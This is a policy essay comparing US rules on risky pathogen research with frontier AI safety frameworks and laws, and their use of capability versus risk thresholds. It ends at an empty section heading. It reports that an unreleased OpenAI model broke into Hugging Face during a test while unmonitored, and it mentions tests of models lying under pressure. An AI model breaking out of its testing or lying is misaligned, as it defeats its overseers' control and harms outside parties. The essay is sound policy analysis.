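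Both camps were fairly content with the new rules. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) described them as broader than the old rules but narrower than a proposal from 2023. Lipsitch gave them an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024), marking them down because the government would not publish details of the projects it evaluated. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins University who has warned against impeding useful virus research, thought the policy's success would depend on how officials interpreted it, but they ended up having almost no time to do so.

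### The executive order and the suspended projects

On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292. The order required officials to replace the policy within 120 days, but they took more than fourteen months.

In the meantime, agencies had to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research". The core of the definition, as reproduced by the University of Maine, is research that changes a disease-causing agent or toxin "by enhancing its pathogenicity or increasing its transmissibility". The order also listed seven outcomes that bring a study under the rules. It applied only to studies that could have significant consequences for society, but did not require that the agent be able to start a pandemic. The penalties were much harsher than before, with immediate loss of funding and a ban of up to five years on new federal life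 sciences grants.

The funding agencies reviewed the projects, at first checking only whether each one met the definition. In June, NIH told grantees that it would end support for such work in countries of concern or with poor oversight, and suspend support for the rest. NIH (2025) said it would consider no exceptions, and researchers had until 30 June, less than two weeks, to check their own projects. The 2014 funding pause, by contrast, had let the head of an agency exempt urgent work.

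In July, NIH suspended about 40 projects. According to NIH's account in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, staff at NIAID listed the projects that could meet the definition, then removed the ones they judged not to be dangerous. NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, considered that judgement improper and ordered them to submit the full list. The 40 were therefore projects that might qualify on a broad reading, and no expert had yet decided whether they did.

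About half of the awards concerned tuberculosis. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on the disease, counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards. It also reported that Memoli, in a letter to the White House, had flagged another 172 awards of all kinds for possible suspension. The 2014 pause had affected 18 NIH projects.

Tuberculosis is a useful test of the definition because it scores so differently on the three factors in the usual risk calculation. Four of the 13 laboratory infections that Klotz found in NIH's incident reports were latent tuberculosis, so on infection rates alone it looks like one of the more dangerous pathogens to work with. But it spreads slowly and antibiotics can usually cure it, so one infected worker is very unlikely to start a runaway outbreak. A strain that resisted the standard drugs would be more serious, but still far less dangerous than a pandemic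 flu. Even roughly multiplying the three factors would have put the risk of most tuberculosis work far below that of the ferret experiments.

Critics of gain-of-function research also objected to the list, according to Reason (2025), saying that it included bacteria and fungi that posed minimal risk to the public. Some of them had earlier been disappointed that the order did not immediately ban all funding for work that met its definition. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health noted at the time that Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, while other experts found its wording vague and too broad.

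### The seven prohibited categories

The replacement arrived in the summer of 2026. White House officials approved the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) on 20 July and released it on 28 July. It bars federal funding for any research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of these outcomes:

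- making a biological agent's effects more harmful;
- weakening the immune response to it, or the protection a vaccine gives;
- helping it resist drugs or other treatments, or escape detection;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse;
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

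The first category includes "mirror" organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. Some scientists fear that these organisms could threaten all forms of life.

Much ordinary research on infectious disease involves one of the seven, so the definition depends on its second condition, that the work "could result in significant negative societal consequences". A pandemic, a surge of patients that impairs hospitals, or trade losses in an important farm commodity would all count. A footnote adds that when research contributes to drugs or vaccines, officials should weigh that benefit against the possible harm. The policy therefore includes a risk-benefit comparison, though it otherwise reads as a flat prohibition.

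The new list classifies several cases from the Gryphon assessment differently from the 2017 rules. Its categories now clearly cover making seasonal flu unrecognisable to people's immune systems. They also cover breeding resistance to a new drug, which Gryphon had called essential, though the footnote would presumably still allow that work if reviewers interpreted it generously.

The government's list of prohibited work includes recreating the 1918 flu virus, which Gryphon had used ten years earlier as its benchmark for acceptable risk. This gives some support to the critics who objected to that benchmark.

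### Who decides, and by what test

A scientist applying for federal money must first attest in writing whether the project is dangerous gain-of-function research, could become so, or is neither. An official at the institution certifies the application. If the project could become dangerous gain-of-function research, the scientist and a committee of at least five experts at the institution must prepare a full risk-benefit assessment and a plan for reducing the risk. Both documents go to a new independent board, which should answer within 90 days.

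The board is to include specialists in fields from microbiology and ethics to law enforcement. Members must have no conflicts of interest, and their names are to be public. The board will report its recommendations every year. These reports should reveal more than the titles and outcomes HHS published under the 2017 system, although the government can withhold details for security or commercial reasons.

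NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, argued in The Wall Street Journal that agencies would no longer review their own work, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*. Senator Rand Paul had tried several times to legislate a stronger check, an independent agency that would approve risky projects before any department could fund them, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*. The 2026 board is a partial step toward such an agency. It makes a recommendation, but the funding agencies set it up and one of them still awards the grant.

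It also helps with the weak point of the 2017 system, in which the board saw only the projects an agency chose to refer. The new board can audit up to 25% of the projects whose scientists declared nothing. If it picks them at random, a project that should have been declared has at least a 75% chance of escaping the audit in any given year, though the agency may still notice the error.

The board's "risk-benefit assessment" is limited to making sure that a project does not meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research. Reviewers under the earlier policies could approve a dangerous experiment if its expected benefits were large enough, but under this policy large benefits help only if they keep the experiment outside the definition. Projects can get an answer within 30 days through an expedited route if their potential benefits exceed their potential risks and they either respond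 to a declared emergency or are critical to national security.

The definition of the plan for reducing risk makes the task harder. It states that the plan "is not a plan on how to allow" either dangerous or potentially dangerous research, but the same document permits potentially dangerous research after review and requires such a plan for it. The definition most likely means that scientists must redesign the experiment until it no longer threatens to produce one of the seven outcomes, though a cautious university lawyer could read it as a reason to submit nothing.

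A scientist whose work unexpectedly meets the definition must stop it immediately and report it within 24 hours. A scientist or institution that fails to recognise and report such work can lose federal funding and be barred from new life sciences funding for up to five years. Grant terms must also make compliance "material" to payment, a term from the False Claims Act, under which the government can sue for three times its losses.

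The ban does not cover most private research, and extending it to that research would require new legislation. But an institution that takes federal money must report any dangerous work it does with other funds. Purely computational research is also exempt unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. A research team may therefore use federal support to design a dangerous virus on a computer, but may not plan to build it. The White House is to convene a group to monitor developments that combine AI and biology.

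### The missing guidance

Much of this awaits guidance from the agencies. They had 120 days to issue it. That period ended on 17 November counting from the policy's date, or 25 November counting from its release. A separate passage gives them 180 days, until January 2027. The independent board was due in October.

Neither seems to have appeared on time. In *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes with entries up to 16 November, Harvard Medical School still had the policy under future changes and advised institutions to keep watching for guidance. By then, NIH had published its instructions for a related policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA.

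The delay most affects the people whose work stopped in 2025. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), their projects stay suspended until both the guidance and the board exist. According to Huxiu's translation, several of the suspended studies concern antibodies and do not use pathogens directly, and NIH has since paused at least a few more studies.

### The reception of the ban

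In *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the health department's preparedness office (ASPR) presented the policy as a simplification, calling it "a single, clear standard", and denied any intention to impede basic research or the development of medical countermeasures. The policy gave people who had wanted the ferret experiments stopped since 2011 much of what they sought, including an explicit prohibition, a reviewer outside the funding agency, and penalties large enough to matter to institutions.

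Lipsitch, by now at Stanford University, had spent more than a decade asking for tighter rules and was still uneasy. In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026), he said that the ways officials could apply the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". The policy's wording allows for both. A lenient reviewer could use the footnote on medical benefits to approve most flu research, since nearly all of it may eventually help with vaccines. A strict reviewer could refuse a tuberculosis study because it changes how the bacterium responds to a drug.

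Gronvall was harsher, and thought the policy was meant "to put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious disease. She also pointed out that scientists often can't predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they do it. Arturo Casadevall had made nearly the same complaint about the 2014 pause. A wrong prediction then might have led to a paused grant, but under the 2026 policy, a university that fails to recognise and report an unexpected result could lose its federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

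The American Society for Microbiology thought the broad categories would hinder the country's response to future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of banning useful research.

The 2025 suspensions are some evidence of the chilling effect, though it is too early to say how large it will be. NIH was told to list anything that might qualify, and it suspended about two dozen tuberculosis projects that hardly anyone had considered a pandemic threat. Universities filling in attestations under threat of penalty have the same incentive to list too many projects. The independent board could correct this by clearing such projects quickly, and its first few decisions will probably influence behaviour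 more than the definitions do.

### Words in place of numbers

Each of these policies described likelihood and harm in words. None required anyone to calculate the probability of a pandemic, and none set a limit on it.

| | Likelihood that the experiment produces the outcome | Harm that brings it under the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 policies | "Reasonably anticipated" | Uncontrollable spread and serious disease |
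| 2024 policy, enhanced pathogens | "Reasonably anticipated" | Uncontrollable spread and moderate or severe disease |
| 2025 order | "Seek or achieve" | "Significant societal consequences" |
| 2026 policy | "Substantial risk" for a ban, "could potentially" for a review | "Significant negative societal consequences" |

The 2026 policy comes closest to a threshold when it explains the phrase "have the potential". Research has the potential for an outcome if relevant experts would expect that outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. The policy does not explain "substantial risk" in this way. Suppose virologists give an experiment a 10% chance of making a virus more transmissible. That chance is surely non-trivial, so the project needs a review. The project can be funded only if the risk is not also substantial, and reasonable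 reviewers could disagree about that.

These words also describe a different probability from the one that Lipsitch, Inglesby and Fouchier argued about. They estimated how likely a dangerous virus was to escape and spread once a laboratory had it, whereas the policy depends on how likely the laboratory is to make it. For escape, the policy requires only that serious consequences "could" follow, and even Fouchier's estimate of one spreading infection in 33 billion years is compatible with that word. Excellent containment, on which Fouchier's whole case rested, therefore helps a scientist very little under the ban.

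A reasonable argument for this approach is that officials who distrust all the accident estimates can still judge whether an experiment is designed to make a virus spread better. But the rule can't distinguish well between experiments with very different chances of causing a disaster. The 2017 policies required a pathogen to be both transmissible and virulent, in line with Gryphon's results for H5N1. Under the 2026 list, extra harm is sufficient on its own if the consequences could be serious enough.

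Outside the rules, the old calculations were used mainly in journalism and in later work by the people who had made them, such as Klotz's figure of roughly 2.4% for the chance of a pandemic from 14 flu facilities over five years. In Congress, attention moved towards deliberate misuse, which the 2014 figures had left out. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, testified at a Senate hearing on gain-of-function research in August 2022. In the title of his testimony, he warned that credibly identifying a pandemic virus would trigger the immediate spread of "agents as lethal as nuclear devices" (MIT Media Lab, *Kevin Esvelt testifies before Senate Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Spending Oversight*, 2022).

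The risk of misuse grows with the number of people who could make the virus from published information, and it continues after the research ends, whereas the risk of accidents depends on the number of laboratories and falls when they close. If 1,000 people could make the virus and each had a one in a million chance per year of releasing it, the yearly chance of a release would be about 0.1%. If every release caused a pandemic, that would match the top of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range for one laboratory. But the one in a million figure is invented, and accident records could not provide a better one. Anyone persuaded by Esvelt's warning therefore has a reason to prohibit certain experiments without waiting for better accident data.

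Better data on laboratory accidents may still become available. In August 2026, NIH proposed a new biosafety policy that would replace its rules on genetically modified organisms and also cover natural agents that cause human disease. According to NIH's summary of changes (2026), institutions would have to report every confirmed or potential laboratory-acquired infection and any incident at BSL-3 or BSL-4, using a standard template. The public comment period closed in October, and NIH is still considering the draft.

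Reports of this kind give only the number of infections, and calculating a rate also requires the amount of work done. Klotz had counted only the institutions that had reported an incident. The draft would require every institution to get NIH's approval of a written assurance and renew it every four years. A complete list of those institutions would let future calculations include those with no incidents to report.

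## Thresholds in frontier AI safety frameworks

US policy on dangerous pathogens has never set a limit on the probability of a pandemic. In May 2024, AI companies made a promise that sounded as if it might lead to probability limits for their own products. The UK Government announced at a summit in Seoul that 16 companies, including OpenAI and xAI, would each publish a safety framework. In it, each company would specify when severe risks from its most advanced models, known as frontier models, would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. A company that could not keep the risks below its own thresholds would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies had until a summit in France in early 2025 to define the thresholds.

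Some developers already had frameworks. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, with "AI Safety Levels" loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. By the time the nonprofit evaluator METR compared the industry's policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twelve developers had published one.

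The Seoul promise left companies free to define a threshold by a model's capabilities, by an estimate of risk, by the safeguards in place or by the setting in which people use the model, as long as it was possible to tell when a model had crossed it. Governments were no more specific. Twenty-seven countries agreed at the same summit to develop shared "risk thresholds", but the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* describes this as agreeing when "model capabilities could pose 'severe risks'". That description covers what a model can do but doesn't specify how likely a disaster has to be before it is intolerable.

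### Capabilities, test results and risks

Documents on AI safety use the word "threshold" for three different things:

- **A capability threshold** describes something a model can do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one for models that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage.
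- **A limit on a test result** is a score that a model must stay above or below. Under xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, the company may deploy a model if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of restricted questions, such as requests for help with biological weapons.
- **A risk threshold** limits the probability or expected amount of harm. The UK's Health and Safety Executive proposed in 2001 that an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than once in 5,000 years.

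xAI's 1 in 20 is easy to mistake for a risk threshold because it looks like a probability. But it is the share of test questions that a model answers, and the chance of an attack could be far higher or far lower. Someone who rephrases a forbidden question 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer if each attempt independently succeeds 5% of the time. On the other hand, few people ask such questions with the intention of killing anyone, and most of those who do would fail even with the answer. The same framework sets a limit of 1 in 2 on a test of whether models lie under pressure. A model could lie in 49% of the test cases and still pass.

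Test results can also prompt a closer look. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), "indicative thresholds" are scores, chosen in advance, that suggest a model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. Crossing one is not treated as conclusive, so an internal Safety Advisory Group then reviews all the evidence, including how good the tests were, and can ask for more expensive studies, such as laboratory trials.

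Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework combined capability with risk. It defined a critical capability in biology partly by whether a model's help would result in "additional expected harm at severe scale". The gain-of-function estimates tried to calculate expected harm, so this definition resembles a risk threshold, but it does not specify how much additional expected harm is too much. Google DeepMind (2025) also wrote that its assessments now include "explicit determinations of risk acceptability", though such determinations need not be numerical.

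### What the company frameworks require

The table compares four frameworks. Anthropic (2026) still listed its July version as current on 2 December 2026.

| Framework | What triggers action | Harm in view | Limit on probability, and period | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Capability to help make weapons, commit sabotage or automate research | "Existential threats" and harms of similar gravity | None | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and a trust must approve in some cases |
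| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High" or "Critical" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | None | Chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | "Tracked" and "critical" capability levels | "Severe" harm | None | Internal governance bodies |
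| xAI, August 2025 | Results on chosen tests | Over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | None | Staff responsible for each risk |

None of the four sets a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe, or a period over which to measure it. A reader therefore cannot tell whether a company would accept a 1% chance of catastrophe over a model's lifetime, a 1% chance each year, or neither.

The companies' definitions also cover very different scales of harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people", or economic losses of hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the worst potential harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and gives no number of deaths. One of its thresholds concerns new chemical and biological weapons whose consequences could match or exceed those of Covid-19, which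 killed millions. A model that could help someone kill 5,000 people could clearly cause severe harm by OpenAI's definition, but might not pose a catastrophic risk on a strict reading of Anthropic's.

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the people who assess the risk do not make the final decision. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a delegate decides, and can do so without the group. A board committee reviews these decisions, and the board can reverse them. At Anthropic, staff draft a Risk Report every three to six months, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. Outside experts must review the report if it covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version leaves out important information. They may publish their disagreements but cannot stop a release.

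### From absolute to marginal risk

Anthropic's earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) came closer to a commitment on absolute risk. The company promised not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". Anthropic did not specify what level was acceptable, but the promise did not depend on anyone else's behaviour.

The February 2026 rewrite changed this. Anthropic now describes what the whole industry would need to do to keep catastrophic risk low, and separately lists what it plans to do itself. It says it cannot commit to following on its own the recommendations it makes for the industry. If one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but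 looks likely enough to prepare for.

The policy therefore allows Anthropic to argue that its models add relatively little to the danger that other companies' models already create. This argument from marginal risk resembles Gryphon's comparison of modified viruses with natural ones, and it has a similar weakness. Suppose that other developers' models create a 1% yearly chance of a disaster that kills 10 million people, and that one more model adds 0.1 percentage points. The addition looks modest beside the existing risk, but it amounts to 10,000 expected deaths a year. The same addition would look even smaller if other developers took greater risks.

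Anthropic's framework has some protection against abuse of the marginal risk argument. In its reports, Anthropic must analyse the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, and must acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is small. When marginal risk is a major factor in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must both approve the report. Anthropic also promises that if it has a highly capable model and is clearly ahead of its competitors, it will delay development until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

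OpenAI has a narrower version of the same exception. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

Both companies measure capabilities against a fixed baseline. OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons uses a hypothetical world in which the best AI models are those of 2023. A fixed date matters because small increases in risk accumulate. If each new model made an attack 20% more likely than the previous one, a company that compared each model only with its predecessor might approve five in a row, by which time attacks would be about two and a half times as likely. Gryphon's benchmark, by contrast, changed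 from the 1918 virus to the 1957 virus within two months.

### A threshold that is hard to pin down

Some capability thresholds are defined with numbers. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. In the policy's example of doubling, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain, so two years' progress in one year would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

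These figures make the threshold more precise, but it is still not easy to apply. The second test requires someone to decide how fast progress would have been without AI and whether automation caused the difference. In February 2026, while an earlier version was in force, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the threshold for automated research, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

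Anthropic then revised the definition in April and again in July. The July version clarifies that steady overall progress does not meet the acceleration test, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. The company reasons that steady progress may continue as it is, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. That choice is defensible, but when a company rewrites a threshold as its models approach it, outsiders have trouble telling a correction from a convenient loosening. If the company stated how much risk the threshold was supposed to prevent, outsiders could check the change against that.

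Anthropic had also dropped a numerical safety margin. Its first policy required a sixfold buffer in effective computing power, so that tests would give warning before a model reached a dangerous level. In 2024 the company replaced this with informal forecasts, because the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be.

The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) states its main claims in words rather than numbers. For example, it describes expected harm from known misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) as "low", and severe unknown misalignment throughout a model's behaviour as "very unlikely". When Anthropic introduced these reports in February, it said they would "quantify risk across all our deployed models".

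### Astra reaches "Critical"

OpenAI's framework, which had a serious test in 2026, defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model with High capability significantly increases an existing risk, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model with Critical capability creates a new kind of threat and needs safeguards even during development. In cybersecurity, for example, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The April 2025 text specified none, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical capability.

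In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical levels, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company also paused one type of training for about two weeks and put its largest training run on hold. New monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covered.

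On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold and described the stronger safeguards it would need for release. The model was the first that OpenAI had put at that level.

OpenAI slowed down for weeks and used a lot of computing power without anyone having to agree on the probability of a catastrophic cyberattack. This is good evidence that a capability threshold can change what a company does. A company relying on a risk threshold might have spent that time arguing about that probability.

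But the threshold did not specify how much risk was acceptable. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI decides what is sufficient. OpenAI also had to write its standard for Critical models while developing one, with a commercial reason to finish quickly.

A capability threshold also gives no protection when a company misjudges the capability. Constantin reported that in the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's framework partly allows for such errors by treating each test of a model as a lower bound on what people may later get it to do. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes another partial remedy, new "tracked" levels that trigger an assessment when a risk becomes significant but before it is critical.

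### The figures in the law

The legal texts contain more numbers than the company frameworks. These numbers mostly define how large a harm must be to count, and none of them limits how likely that harm may be.

| Text | Size of harm | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (2025) | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | "Foreseeable and material risk" |
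| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | "Unreasonable risk" |
| EU code of practice (2025) | No figure | Developer decides what is acceptable |

California's definition of catastrophic risk covers only certain routes to harm, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. Those developers set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and must explain them in a published framework.

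California's threshold of 50 people matches the number in the British rule for industrial sites, but only the British rule attaches a frequency to it. That frequency is 1 in 5,000 a year, so an engineer can determine whether a chemical plant passes. In California, a lawyer has to argue about whether the risk is "material". A 1 in 100 chance of killing 60 people surely is, and a 1 in 10 billion chance surely is not, but the law does not define where the line falls between them.

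Unlike California's law, New York's original bill banned developers from deploying a model that would create an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, though it would have left courts to decide what was unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that dropped this ban and brought the text close to California's.

These legal thresholds are much lower than the companies' own. OpenAI's "thousands" of victims is at least 40 times California's 50, and its "hundreds of billions" of dollars is at least 200 times California's $1 billion. A disaster that killed 200 people would therefore be catastrophic under California's law but not "severe" in OpenAI's main framework. Companies handle this difference by writing separate documents. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, and the company addresses the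 statutory definitions elsewhere. OpenAI (2026) published a second framework in May 2026 to cover its legal duties in California and the EU, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring a risk threshold. Signing is voluntary, and following the code is one way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter sets out a procedure similar to those used in nuclear regulation. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of each major risk, compare the result with acceptance criteria written in advance, and go ahead only if the risk is acceptable.

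The code's detailed requirements are much more permissive. The criteria must include measurable tiers based on a model's capabilities, with a margin for error. Developers may add risk estimates to these tiers but do not have to. The estimates can be labels such as "moderate", so a company can follow the code without stating a probability. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has this structure, with a section on accepting risk followed by tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. METR's free template for such documents (2025) also has a section for predicting when models will reach higher tiers.

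Congress has passed no comparable law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, published on 4 December 2026, describes three major federal proposals: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would let the government block dangerous models. This would address who can overrule a company, which current state laws do not, but officials would still need a way to decide which models are too dangerous.

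### Limits in nuclear power, aviation and heavy industry

Other dangerous industries have risk thresholds in the strict sense, and their regulators had reasons for the numbers they chose. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden accidental death that people living near a plant already face. That is hard to calculate for each reactor, so engineers mostly use a substitute goal that serious core damage should occur no more than about once in 10,000 years of operation. A similar guideline limits large, early releases of radiation to once in 100,000 years.

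Aviation regulators want any single failure that could destroy a large airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. They reached this number in four steps:

1. Historically, there had been about one serious accident per million flight hours.
2. About 10% of those accidents came from faults in the aircraft's systems, or one per 10 million hours.
3. Regulators assumed that a design might have about 100 possible failures that could each destroy the aircraft.
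4. Dividing the allowance among them gives one per billion hours for each.

AI developers could copy the method of setting an overall risk limit and dividing it up. If a government accepted a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an AI catastrophe, and ten frontier models were in use, each could be allowed a yearly chance of about 1 in 10,000. This would also help with Anthropic's worry about acting alone, because each company's share would not grow when its competitors behaved badly.

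The first step is the difficult one. Aviation regulators had an accident rate to start from. Nuclear engineers can roughly check their models against the record of the world's power reactors, which have had at least five severe core meltdowns in about 20,000 reactor-years. That rate, at least one per 4,000 reactor-years, is at least 2.5 times the American goal, although most of those reactors were outside the United States. The AI industry has no comparable record of catastrophes. By the rule of three, showing from experience alone that a model's yearly risk is below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 model-years without a disaster.

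The limits also come from industries whose accidents are usually local. The British limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for an accident that kills 50 people equals 0.01 expected deaths a year. If the permitted frequency falls in proportion as the death toll rises, a disaster that kills 10 million people should happen no more than once in a billion years. The lowest 2014 estimate for one flu laboratory, 2,000 expected deaths a year, is 200,000 times the British limit. Fouchier's figures, combined with the 2014 death tolls, give 0.00005 to 0.05 expected deaths a year, a range that includes the limit.

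Even that line treats one enormous accident as no worse than many small ones with the same total deaths. Dutch guidelines for hazardous sites are stricter, because an accident that kills ten times as many people should be 100 times rarer. One that kills 10 people should happen no more than once in 100,000 years, and one that kills 100 no more than once in 10 million. Extended to a global catastrophe, the Dutch rule gives a limit so low that no analyst could show that an AI model or a flu laboratory met it.

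### The argument over explicit risk thresholds

*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) makes the best-known case for explicit limits on risk. It suggests a rule that the chance of cybercriminals using a model to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points. Such a rule limits the risk of harm, which is what people care about. A capability threshold is a proxy for that risk, and it depends on an unstated assumption about how much harm the capability would cause. If that assumption is wrong, a company can follow its framework and still impose an enormous risk.

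Their recommendation was more cautious than their argument. They wanted companies to define risk thresholds and use them to help choose capability thresholds, but to base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk are unreliable. Nuclear regulators do something similar when they start from an acceptable risk of death for a person and derive from it an acceptable risk of damage to the reactor core. They thought risk thresholds should play a more direct part in companies' decisions if the estimates improve, and that regulators were ultimately the most legitimate people to set these thresholds.

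A hypothetical example shows how hard the translation would be for AI. Suppose a government allows a model to add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack, and ten groups attempt one each year. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by at most about 1 in 100,000. No experiment with human volunteers could detect so small a change, because ruling it out would take around 300,000 attempts even if nobody succeeded. Researchers can instead measure how much a model helps with each step of a task and combine the results, but they then have to make assumptions like those in Gryphon's fault trees.

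The strongest reason to prefer capability thresholds is that a tester can find out whether a model solves a laboratory problem that usually needs an expert, but nobody can test how many people want to start a pandemic or how many would give up halfway. A precise risk limit may also mislead people when the estimate is poor, because a company can adjust a few uncertain inputs until its model passes. Fouchier lowered his estimate 200,000-fold by applying four assumed factors, each of which he considered reasonable.

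A risk limit can still be useful when estimates are very uncertain. If experts put a model's yearly risk between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 10,000, and the limit is 1 in 1,000, they can approve the model without settling their disagreement. The disagreement matters only when the range includes the limit. In that case, a company that relies on capability thresholds is also uncertain about the risk, but its framework does not require it to say so.

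Later proposals try to keep the advantages of both approaches. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Deepika Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, advises companies to aim for "good, not perfect" thresholds while data are scarce. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), by Siméon Campos and colleagues, proposes that a company first state how much risk it will tolerate, then set pairs of measurable conditions chosen to keep the remaining risk within that tolerance. If a model reaches a certain score on a dangerous task, the safeguards must reach a certain level of effectiveness. The pairs would still rest on estimates, but outsiders could see what the company was aiming for and dispute the step they found weakest.

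In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay supporting AI legislation, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with "some fixed, random probability of disaster", because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. This is a good reason to distrust a single number for the danger of AI in general, but a weaker objection to a limit on risk. The risk of a reactor meltdown also depends on how people build and run the reactor, and the limit is meant to make them do it well.

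Some biosecurity specialists have drawn directly on pathogen policy in their advice on AI. Thomas Inglesby, who wrote the 2014 laboratory estimate with Marc Lipsitch, co-authored *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of AI Models* (2024) with Jaspreet Pannu and others. They argued that biologists' long experience of identifying dangerous research could help decide which AI capabilities to test for. In their view, evaluators should concentrate on whether models could help cause outbreaks that could become pandemics, and should test models before release, while there is still time to add safeguards.

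The proposal borrows the list of dangerous outcomes from biology but leaves out the kind of probability calculation that Inglesby called for in 2014. Lists are easier to agree on, and testing for a listed capability can start immediately. But a regulator cannot use a list to decide how much of a listed capability is acceptable once a model has it, and OpenAI is already in that position with Astra and cyberattacks.

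## Estimates of the probability of AI-enabled catastrophe

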